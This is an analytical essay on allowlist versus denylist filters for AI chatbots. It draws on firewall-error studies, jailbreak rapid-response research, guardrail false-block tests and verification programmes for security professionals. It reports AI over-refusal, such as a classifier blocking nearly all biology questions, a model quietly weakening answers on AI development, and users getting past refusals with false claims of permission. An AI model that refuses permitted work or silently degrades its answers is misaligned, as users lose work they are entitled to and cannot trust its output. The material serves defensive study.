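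2. Allow anyone to reach the mail server on port 25, the usual port for email.
3. Allow head office to reach the payroll server on port 22, the usual port for remote administration.
4. Deny all.

The firewall tries the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. A customer who opens the bank's website matches rule 1. A stranger who tries to reach the payroll server matches none of the three "allow" rules, so rule 4 blocks the attempt. If someone discovers a flaw next year in a service on port 5000, the bank doesn't have to edit its rules, whereas under default allow it would have to add one.

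NIST gives the reason for this ending in its firewall guide, SP 800-41, summarised in *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009). An organisation should generally block any traffic that its policy doesn't expressly permit, because it doesn't need that traffic. Blocking it lowers the risk of attack and can reduce network load. *The firewall must deny network communications traffic by default* (STIG Viewer, 2025), a US defence rule, still requires "deny all, permit by exception" and rates a failure to do so as high severity.

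Rule 4 never needs editing, but Radack advises organisations to change the rules above it whenever they add an application or a machine, to put every change through a formal process, and to review the whole set periodically.

### What Wool found in real firewalls

Companies rarely let outsiders read their firewall rules, so there was little evidence of how well they followed such advice until Wool (2004) examined 37 sets of rules in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*. Wool's team had collected them in 2000 and 2001 from Check Point firewalls at banks, telephone companies, hospitals and other organisations. Wool looked for 12 errors, such as letting any service in from outside or letting people manage the firewall over an unencrypted connection.

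Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% of the firewalls had at least one rule that let any service in, which largely defeats the purpose of ending with "deny all". Only one firewall had just a single error.

Wool also measured how complicated each set was:

complexity = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2,

where *objects* are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules refer to, and *i* is the number of network connections on the firewall. The last term counts the pairs of networks between which traffic can pass. A firewall with 144 rules, 968 objects and four connections has a complexity of 144 + 968 + 6 = 1,118. The number of errors rose with complexity, roughly as

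errors ≈ ln(complexity) + 1.5,

which predicts 8.5 errors for that firewall. The only ones with three errors or fewer had a complexity below 100, though two others that simple had at least six.

A larger study, Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, covered 84 sets of rules from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point firewalls and 30 from Cisco's. This time Wool looked for 36 errors that could occur in either make. Of these firewalls, 42% let in Microsoft's file-sharing services, which several internet worms had used to spread. More than 60% had a rule allowing any service to any destination. With a new measure of complexity that worked for both makes, the relationship was

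errors ≈ 8 log₁₀(complexity) − 10.

A complexity of 1,000 therefore predicts 14 errors, and 10,000 predicts 22.

Both samples probably make firewalls look worse than they were. The organisations had chosen to have their rules audited, often perhaps because they suspected a problem, and Wool had co-founded a company that sells software for such audits. But Wool counted only breaches of general good practice, without knowing what each organisation wanted to permit, so he would have missed many rules that were wrong for that organisation. The data are also about 20 years old. *Provably Secure Networks* (2017) describes a more recent example, a firewall at the Technical University of Munich that had about 2,983 rules in 2013. It generally protected internal machines from outside access, but with many exceptions, and the policy that the researchers computed for it didn't exactly match its configuration.

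Wool recommends giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. The formula predicts more errors in total with this approach, between 11 and 12 for each of two firewalls with a complexity of 500, compared with 14 for one with a complexity of 1,000. But each error exposes less of the network. For the same reason, a bank could run separate chatbots for mortgages and cards, each with a short list of permitted requests, so that an overly broad entry in one list wouldn't affect the other chatbot.

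Nearly all the errors Wool counted made the firewall too permissive. One likely reason is that, as Saltzer and Schroeder noticed, mistakes that block access are more likely to be caught than mistakes that allow it. An employee who can't reach a server complains, and an administrator adds a rule. When the employee leaves, nobody complains that the rule is still there. Wool didn't track individual firewalls over time, so the studies can't confirm this explanation, but one result fits it. Check Point introduced safer default settings in version 4.1, and firewalls running that version or later had 7.2 errors on average, compared with 9.6 for older versions. Wool thought the improvement was limited because administrators who upgraded an existing firewall kept all their old rules.

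An allowlist for a chatbot could grow in the same way, since every customer complaint gives the bank a reason to add an entry or loosen one.

### How a fixed rule came to permit more

A firewall rule can also become more permissive without anyone editing it. When each service had its own port, opening port 443 did little more than let people read web pages. Developers then moved email, file storage, phone calls and office software into the browser. Most firewalls already had the web port open, so new services could use it without any rule change. A packet firewall doesn't examine packet contents, so it treats all these services alike.

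Other kinds of machines also acquired web pages for controlling them. *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (Wool, 2009), the longer version of the second study, lists printers, phone switches, routers and even firewalls among the sensitive ones. An administrator who once allowed web traffic to every machine so that people could read the company's website may therefore have opened the printers' control pages to strangers. Wool counted it as an error if web traffic from outside could reach more than 256 addresses, because very few networks have that many web servers.

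Attackers used the open port. Radack wrote in 2009 that threats had once been most common in the lower layers of network traffic, which deal with addresses and ports, but were now common in applications. Securosis, a security research firm, conceded that most attacks were aimed at web applications but still recommended default deny because many others tried unusual ports. Newer firewalls also inspect the contents of permitted traffic, for example to block certain kinds of email attachment, but this brings back the problem of recognising what is harmful.

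Rule 1 lets in every message to the bank's chatbot, although the bank may have written the rule long before it had a chatbot. The effect of an entry in the chatbot's own allowlist can also change after the bank writes it. Suppose the bank permits "questions about payments" when the chatbot can only explain fees. If it later connects the chatbot to its payment system, the filter may allow "send £900 to this account" under the same entry. The bank should therefore review the allowlist whenever it gives the chatbot a new power, even if the permitted topics stay the same.

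### What forces a change in an AI filter

The two kinds of AI filter need attention on different occasions:

| What changes | Intended-use filter | Forbidden-use filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers find a new jailbreak | Usually no edit, unless the jailbreak resembles a permitted request | New training examples or a new line in the policy |
| The bank decides to prohibit another kind of content | No edit if the content was already out of scope | A new category, with a description or examples |
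| The bank launches a product or feature | A new entry, and a check that customers' questions pass | Usually no edit |
| The bank takes on a new group of customers, such as small firms | New entries for what they ask about | A check for new false blocks |
| The chatbot starts serving another language | New tests, and perhaps new examples | The same |
| The bank replaces the guard model | New tests and a new threshold | The same |

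New languages and new guard models create work on both kinds of filter. For example, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, a forbidden-use filter, separated harmful texts from harmless ones less well in English than in Russian.

How often an allowlist needs editing depends on the application. A chatbot that only confirms account balances could keep the same list for a year, while one that covers everything a large bank sells might need a new entry every week.

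The bank knows when it will launch a product, so it can update and test an intended-use filter beforehand. Attackers don't announce their plans, so whoever maintains a forbidden-use filter usually has to react after an attack has begun.

But a supplier can maintain one forbidden-use filter for many customers. Suppose it serves 1,000 banks and spends ten working days on each of 50 new attacks a year. That is 500 days of work, or half a day per bank. A bank that edits its own allowlist 12 times a year, at half a day each time, spends six days, and no supplier can decide for it which requests to serve. A small bank could reasonably find the forbidden-use filter less work to maintain even if attacks are far more frequent than product launches, though it would still have to check that the supplier's updates don't block its customers.

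### Retraining after a new jailbreak

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tested in 2024 how quickly a forbidden-use filter could catch up with a new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, started from the view that no defence had yet withstood every jailbreak, so developers should also get better at repairing defences after a failure. Their best method worked as follows:

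1. The developer finds a jailbreak that has succeeded.
2. A language model summarises how it works and writes similar attempts aimed at other harmful requests, 1,000 for each style of attack.
3. The developer trains the input classifier on these attempts, mixed with harmless messages.
4. The developer adjusts the threshold so that the classifier refuses about as many ordinary messages as before.

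They tested it on six styles of jailbreak, using Llama Guard 2 to protect three models. After a single example of each style, the success rate of new attacks in the same styles fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants of those styles that the classifier hadn't trained on, it fell by a factor of more than 15. If 480 in 1,000 attacks had succeeded before the update, about 2 in 1,000 attacks in the same styles would succeed afterward, and about 32 in 1,000 of the variants.

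When the researchers trained the classifier only on the original jailbreaks, 12% of attacks across both test sets still succeeded. Adding the full number of generated examples cut this to about 1.3%. They also had a language model write text patterns to match the attacks. With one example per style, the patterns cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15, but they were much less effective against the variants.

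The best method only slightly increased refusals of harmless messages. The increase might have been a little larger with messages from elsewhere, because the harmless messages used for training and testing came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this shared source may have helped.

The variants were also fixed in advance, so no attacker in the test could study the repaired classifier and try again. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method may design jailbreaks to exploit it. The repair also can't start until the developer finds a successful jailbreak. They assume the developer can do this afterwards, for example through a review that is too slow to block the reply in time.

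They think that rapid response suits misuse where each failure does little damage or the attacker needs the model's help over a long period. It is not enough on its own if a single reply could cause serious harm.

Mrinank Sharma, one of the researchers, later led the work on *Constitutional Classifiers*, which used generated examples to prepare for future attacks. Operators whose guard reads a written policy can now make a first repair even faster by adding a sentence about a new attack, much as Ryt Bank's staff do.

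### Does an allowlist avoid retraining?

Pawelek and colleagues claim that LLMZ+, their firewall-like filter, "does not require retraining", unlike filters that look for malicious prompts. This is true in a narrow sense, because an operator can permit something new by editing LLMZ+'s written instructions. But a guard that blocks forbidden uses also avoids retraining if it takes a written policy, so the advantage comes from using written instructions instead of training.

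LLMZ+ also needs maintenance that the claim leaves out. The best threshold depends on the guard model, so an operator who changes the model has to retest the thresholds. Most of the smallest model's false blocks come from harmless messages such as dates, and Pawelek and colleagues suggest a simple filter that lets these messages skip the guard. Someone has to maintain those exceptions and make sure that the one for dates, for example, matches only a date on its own and not a longer message that contains one. The operator may also have to raise the limit on message length if the chatbot starts to accept complaints, which tend to be longer than balance requests.

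The operator needs a list of the kinds of data each customer can see if it adds the optional check on what the chatbot may disclose. A new feature may therefore require two edits, one for the questions customers ask and one for the information in the answers.

Pawelek and colleagues also say that ending a firewall's rules with "deny all" means administrators don't have to keep an ever-growing list of foreign addresses, exploited ports and other threats. But their typical firewall permits connections from domestic addresses and residential internet providers, and lists of these addresses also go out of date because blocks of internet addresses change hands. Wool's results suggest that many administrators struggled to maintain their lists of permitted traffic.

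The experiment doesn't show how much work LLMZ+ would save, because it tested one simple task at one point in time. A fair test would run both kinds of filter on the same chatbot for a year, through several product launches and new jailbreaks, and record the hours spent on each filter and the mistakes it made between updates.

### The cost of being late

The work of updating a list is only part of the cost of keeping it current. Until someone makes the change, the filter keeps making the same mistake, at a cost of roughly

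days late × mistakes per day × cost of each mistake.

Suppose the bank launches a savings account for children and updates its allowlist four days late. If the filter turns away 60 customers a day and each one phones the bank at a cost of £5, the delay costs £1,200. Now suppose a forbidden-use filter is four days late in recognising a new jailbreak that succeeds ten times a day. The bank might lose less than £1,200 if the 40 successes produce only rude poems, but it loses much more if one of them leads to the theft of £10,000.

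The second delay is likely to be longer. The bank could have avoided the first by updating the filter before the launch, and customers' calls should reveal the mistake within a day or two, but the bank may not learn of the jailbreak for weeks. An allowlist that is updated late therefore tends to cause small losses that come to light quickly, provided customers can complain easily, while the losses from a late denylist update can range from trivial to severe.

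Forgetting to remove an entry has the opposite effect from forgetting to add one. An old ban on a denylist can keep blocking legitimate customers, and an old permission on an allowlist can let an attacker in. According to BeyondMachines, security researchers in 2025 paid $5 for a lapsed web domain that was still on the business software company Salesforce's list of trusted sites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that attackers could have used the flaws the researchers found to steal customer records through Salesforce's AI agents.

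Salesforce recovered the domain and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, started enforcing a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. Its customers then had to maintain their own lists. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains how administrators add an address, or use an asterisk to cover a group of related addresses. Each entry applies throughout the customer's Salesforce system, not just to its AI agents. An asterisk saves work when the entry is added, but it also gives the administrator more addresses to monitor. Reviewing each entry on a set date would help.

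An owner can also reduce the harm from late updates by changing what happens to unlisted cases. In July 2025, Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding assistant, replaced its denylist for commands that the assistant runs automatically with an allowlist, according to AlternativeTo's *Cursor 1.3 adds agent terminal sharing, faster edits, and enterprise controls*. A reply on Cursor's forum to positron's bug report, *Executes commands without permission*, also says that the company was retiring the denylist. With an allowlist, the assistant has to interrupt the programmer to ask about each unlisted command, and programmers use many commands.

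In May 2026 Cursor introduced a new recommended default, described in its *Run Modes*. Actions on the allowlist still run immediately. Other commands run in a sandbox if they can work within its limits, and a classifier reviews the remaining actions. If the classifier blocks one, the assistant can try another approach or ask the programmer for approval. The programmer now often doesn't have to do anything when an entry is missing, so the allowlist can stay short and be edited less often.

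The new default depends more on a classifier's judgement. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* warns that the classifier can make mistakes in both directions, and tells anyone who needs strict control to stay with the allowlist and approve other actions themselves. Cursor calls even the allowlist "best-effort" and says that people can get around it.

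## Wrongly blocked users and ways to let them through

Even an up-to-date filter wrongly blocks some customers. Critics of default deny say it turns away too many legitimate customers. Its supporters reply that a refused customer can phone the bank, while a fraud victim may never get the money back. The harm each rule does to legitimate users depends on how often the filter is wrong, which users it is wrong about, and what those users can do next.

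### The same messages through each filter

Imagine a month in which the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 1,000 are misuse. The intended-use filter wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate messages and misses 5% of the misuse. The forbidden-use filter wrongly blocks 0.2% and misses 20%. The bank could also run the two *in series*, so that a message has to pass both. If their mistakes are independent, the numbers that pass are:

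- legitimate messages: 99,000 × 0.98 × 0.998 ≈ 96,826
- misuse: 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10

A more lenient combination blocks a message only if both filters object to it.

| Setup | Legitimate messages blocked | Misuse let through | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended-use filter | 1,980 | 50 | 32% |
| Forbidden-use filter | 198 | 200 | 80% |
| Both in series | 2,174 | 10 | 31% |
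| Block only if both object | 4 | 240 | 99% |

The intended-use filter turns away 1,782 more customers than the forbidden-use filter and stops 150 more cases of misuse, or about 12 more customers turned away for each extra case stopped. If every wrongly blocked customer makes a phone call that costs the bank £5, the stricter filter pays for itself only if the average case of misuse costs the bank more than about £59. A stolen payment usually costs more than that, but free homework help doesn't.

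The figure of 10 is the least reliable in the table because the filters' mistakes are probably not independent. If a fraudster words a request as an ordinary question about payments, the wording that gets it past the first filter may also lower its score on the second. At worst, the second filter stops none of the 50 cases that get past the intended-use filter. Two filters that use the same guard model are especially likely to share mistakes, like Szappanos's antivirus scanner and the allowlist compiled with it. Shared mistakes matter less for legitimate customers, since the number blocked in series must lie between 1,980 and 2,178 however much the mistakes overlap. A bank can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same disguised requests and counting those that both miss.

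### When misuse is rare

The intended-use filter is right about 98% of legitimate messages, yet two-thirds of the messages it blocks are legitimate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why the same thing happens to software that watches computers for break-ins. Let *p* be the share of events that are intrusions, *d* the share of intrusions that set off an alarm, and *f* the share of harmless events that do. The probability that an alarm is real is then

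pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Axelsson imagined a small site with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches both needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real. Based on studies of people who run power stations and factories, Axelsson thought most operators would lose faith in a system once about half of its alarms were false.

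The argument applies to both kinds of detector that Axelsson discussed. *Anomaly detection* flags whatever is unusual, like a filter that learns only from permitted messages, while *signature detection* looks for known attacks. In the tests Axelsson reviewed, the anomaly detectors' false alarm rates were at least ten times too high, while the best signature detector came close to the target. However, the evidence on anomaly detectors came from a single study, and the signature detectors were far worse at catching new attacks than known ones.

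When Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson published *Outside the Closed World* in 2010, researchers had described many systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like, but few organisations used them. Sommer and Paxson thought machine learning was better at finding things similar to its examples than at recognising something new as an attack. Normal traffic also varies enormously, mistakes can have serious consequences, and an operator can't learn what is wrong from an alarm that only marks traffic as unusual.

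An intended-use filter with a written list avoids some of these problems, because it compares a message with a stated purpose instead of with past traffic. Misuse of a chatbot may be much more common than break-ins were at Axelsson's site. But if 20 of the bank's 100,000 messages were misuse, about 99% of the messages the intended-use filter blocked would be legitimate.

False alarms from input filters also affect different people than those from intrusion detectors. A false intrusion alarm wastes the time of the security officer, who therefore has a reason to complain about the detector. An input filter acts automatically, so its false alarms waste customers' time. Employees have sometimes switched off application allowlisting on their computers, but a bank customer blocked by a filter can only give up or go elsewhere.

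*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a "waiting-time" policy for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A bank could similarly wait for several suspicious messages from one customer before restricting the account. If 2% of legitimate messages raised an alarm at random, three in a row would do so only 8 times in a million. But the alarms aren't random, because a customer who asks about her late mother's account may try three wordings and set off the filter every time. Waiting also doesn't help if a single answer could do serious harm.

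### What tests and complaints show

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* measured false blocks on three large cloud platforms in early 2025. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, didn't name the platforms. It put the same language model behind each one, turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked before. These are the results for the input filters:

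| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Of which code reviews | Of which maths questions | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 65 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 112 |
| 3 | 131 | 25 | 95 | 114 |

Platform 3 blocked two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Unit 42 emphasises that all three filters wrongly blocked requests to review code, perhaps because ordinary code can look like an attack. One blocked script only drew charts of a model's data. Platform 3 wrongly blocked far more maths questions than code reviews, but the other two platforms let every maths question through, so that problem seems specific to Platform 3.

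The strictest settings probably made false blocks a bigger problem in the test than they would be for most customers. Those settings also added less safety than the table suggests, because the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks when Unit 42 switched the input filters off. Platform 3's input filter therefore blocked 131 harmless prompts while stopping at most 14 jailbreaks that the model might have answered. For a company choosing a filter, the relevant attacks are only those that its model doesn't already refuse.

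When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, accepting a much higher rate of false blocks in that subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that harmful and useful research can look alike. For example, scientists have to grow a dangerous pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from snake venom. Blocking too much let Anthropic release the model for other subjects weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a more precise classifier.

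An anonymous tester, seconds0, in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to the model before Anthropic narrowed the filter. The test took 15 questions from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
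| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Maths, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. An older Claude model answered all 120 questions. The overall block rate of 36% means little, because it depends on how many subjects close to biology the tester chose. With so few questions per subject, chance could explain why the filter blocked more school biology than virology, but the difference between biology and the 45 unrelated questions is too large to be due to chance.

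In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology questions set off the filter about 85% less often. That figure includes both correct and false blocks, so the false-block rate may have fallen by a different amount. The filter still covered virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

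At launch, this forbidden-use filter worked like default deny within biology, because its prohibited category was "almost anything about biology". The fix added an allowlist of harmless biology, like the list of permitted chemistry in Constitutional Classifiers.

### The people behind the average

An average false-block rate can hide a group of people whom the filter nearly always blocks. Constitutional Classifiers, for example, rarely blocked ordinary conversations but blocked harmless chemistry much more often. Forbidden-use filters tend to wrongly block people whose legitimate work or study resembles a prohibited use, such as nurses, chemistry students and security staff, while intended-use filters tend to wrongly block people with unusual needs, such as the customer whose mother has died.

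Speakers of less common languages can have trouble with either kind. Suppose 95% of the bank's legitimate messages are in English, with a false-block rate of 1.5%, and the other 5% are in a language that the filter handles badly, with a rate of 12%. The overall rate is

0.95 × 1.5% + 0.05 × 12% ≈ 2%.

The bank's headline figure looks the same as before, although the filter refuses one group eight times as often as the other. In a real test, Mistral (24B) refused most legitimate Hindi questions after Lei and colleagues added their scope reminder.

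Some safety rules make the problem worse. LLMZ+ and Anthropic's classifier for chemical weapons both treat text they can't interpret as suspicious, but a small guard model may fail to interpret a regional dialect or a sentence that mixes two languages. Dialects are harder to test than languages because a bank may record that a customer writes in English but not which dialect. The bank would have to collect messages from speakers of each dialect and calculate a false-block rate for each.

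### Asking, redirecting and reviewing

The bank could respond to a suspicious message according to whether one or both filters flag it. In the invented month, both filters flag 764 messages, of which 760 are misuse, so the bank could refuse those outright. Another 2,400 trigger only one filter, and 2,170 of those are legitimate. For these, the chatbot could ask a clarifying question, such as "Is this about an account at our bank?"

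The benefit depends on how well the answer distinguishes legitimate users from misusers. Suppose the question lets through 90% of the legitimate messages that would otherwise be blocked. If 90% of the misuse also gets through, because anyone can type "yes", the bank blocks 221 legitimate messages and lets through 217 cases of misuse. That is slightly worse on both counts than using the forbidden-use filter alone. If only 20% of the misuse gets through, the bank still blocks 221 legitimate messages but lets through 56 cases of misuse.

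A clarifying question helps when a message is vague, but it is a poor way to find out whether someone is telling the truth. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported in August 2026 that malicious users usually overcame a model's refusals by claiming, without proof, to have permission. A bank can often check a claim in other ways, such as asking a customer to log in before discussing an account, or asking for a death certificate before closing a dead customer's account.

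Redirecting blocked users gives them some help even if the filter was wrong. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker Claude model answers the biology questions that Fable 5's filter blocks, so a student still gets help with natural selection. This is acceptable for dangerous subjects only because the weaker model is less able to help a malicious user. A bank's chatbot could send the customer to a web page or a member of staff, and the Carolina Guide already offers rewordings that the user can click.

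However, users need to know about the redirection. If they don't know that a filter has redirected their request, they can't complain about it, and the developer loses the best source of information about false blocks. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash when people noticed a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page safety document disclosing that the model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about advanced AI development. Critics objected that a tool should either do what its user asks or indicate that it won't. Fable 5 redirected biology and cybersecurity requests more openly, but these redirections could still be hard to trace. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's programming tool recorded the change of model in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had answered.

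Human review can catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. At one minute each, the 2,400 disputed messages would take one bank employee 40 hours a month. The bank can afford that, but a customer reporting a stolen card can't wait until Monday for an answer. Reviewers also have to read private messages, which some customers would dislike more than the occasional refusal.

Appeals take less work because staff read only the messages that people object to. In a letter to a security professional, Anthropic (2026) describes a form for people who have its permission to do sensitive security work but suspect it has wrongly blocked them. Staff review the block and use the report to improve the filter. In its equivalent form, OpenAI asks for the exact error message, the time, the model and a short description of the task. Bank customers are less likely to fill in such forms, so counting appeals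 would underestimate a bank's false blocks.

### Wider access for verified professionals

Defenders and criminals sometimes send identical requests, which no classifier can tell apart from the text alone. For example, a security worker may need an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that a company should fix the flaw. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work" and offered wider access to professionals whose identity Anthropic had checked.

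Such a programme lays an allowlist of people over a denylist of uses. Divide the prohibited set *D* into D₁, the requests that can serve good or bad purposes, and D₂, those that nobody may make. Let *V* be the set of verified users. The filter then blocks a message if

- it belongs to D₂, or
- it belongs to D₁ and its sender isn't in V.

Anything outside D still passes, so the filter is default allow for uses. Within D, it blocks everyone the developer hasn't verified, including professionals, so it is default deny for people.

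Unlike free text, the list of people can be matched exactly. Ordinary software can check which account sent a message, and no clever wording will add an unverified account to the list. But the filter still has to judge which messages belong to D₁ and D₂, so it can wrongly block verified users.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access. *Penetration testing* here means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

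| Level | Main uses | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

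Individuals must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Applicants for Red Team Access must also supply evidence, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report, and confirm that they run background checks. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in the programme to look for misuse. At every level it forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Members may use the access only for their own organisation's security unless they get separate approval to serve clients. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days.

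OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue level covers defensive work, and its Red level covers penetration testing and exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government ID. Members must turn on the wider access before using it, and can't pass it on to their customers. Some models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, apply their standard safeguards to everyone below the Red level.

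Verification in one field doesn't carry over to another. Anthropic's security programme leaves the company's biology safeguards in place, so a toxicologist has to apply to the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. While Anthropic was still working with the US government to set up a programme for life scientists, it limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its less capable Opus models.

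Developers accept this extra work because it lets them unblock legitimate users without loosening the filter for everyone else. Suppose 100 of the 198 legitimate messages that the bank's forbidden-use filter blocks come from charity workers who help fraud victims. If the bank verifies the charities and lets those messages through, it cuts its false blocks from 198 to 98. If someone at the charities also sends five fraudulent requests, at most five more cases of misuse get through. Raising the threshold for everybody could let through the same 100 messages, but it would also loosen the filter for every fraudster who uses the chatbot.

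Verification establishes who people are but not what they intend. An approved employee can turn dishonest, and a thief can steal an approved account, just as intruders stole Bit9's power to vouch for software. The rules on security keys and stored data are meant to reduce that risk. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programme to the checks banks run on customers, which include extra scrutiny for those who seem riskier and continued monitoring after they open an account.

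These programmes can also shift false blocks onto people with fewer credentials. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards in the morning and approved within three hours. It also reports an impression that early approvals favoured people with published work and a link to a particular organisation. One quick approval is weak evidence of the usual wait, and Anthropic says that reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target. Independent researchers can apply for the lowest level of access, but to reach the next level, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a year-old business registration, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Newcomers may be unable to do the work that would qualify them without first having the tool.
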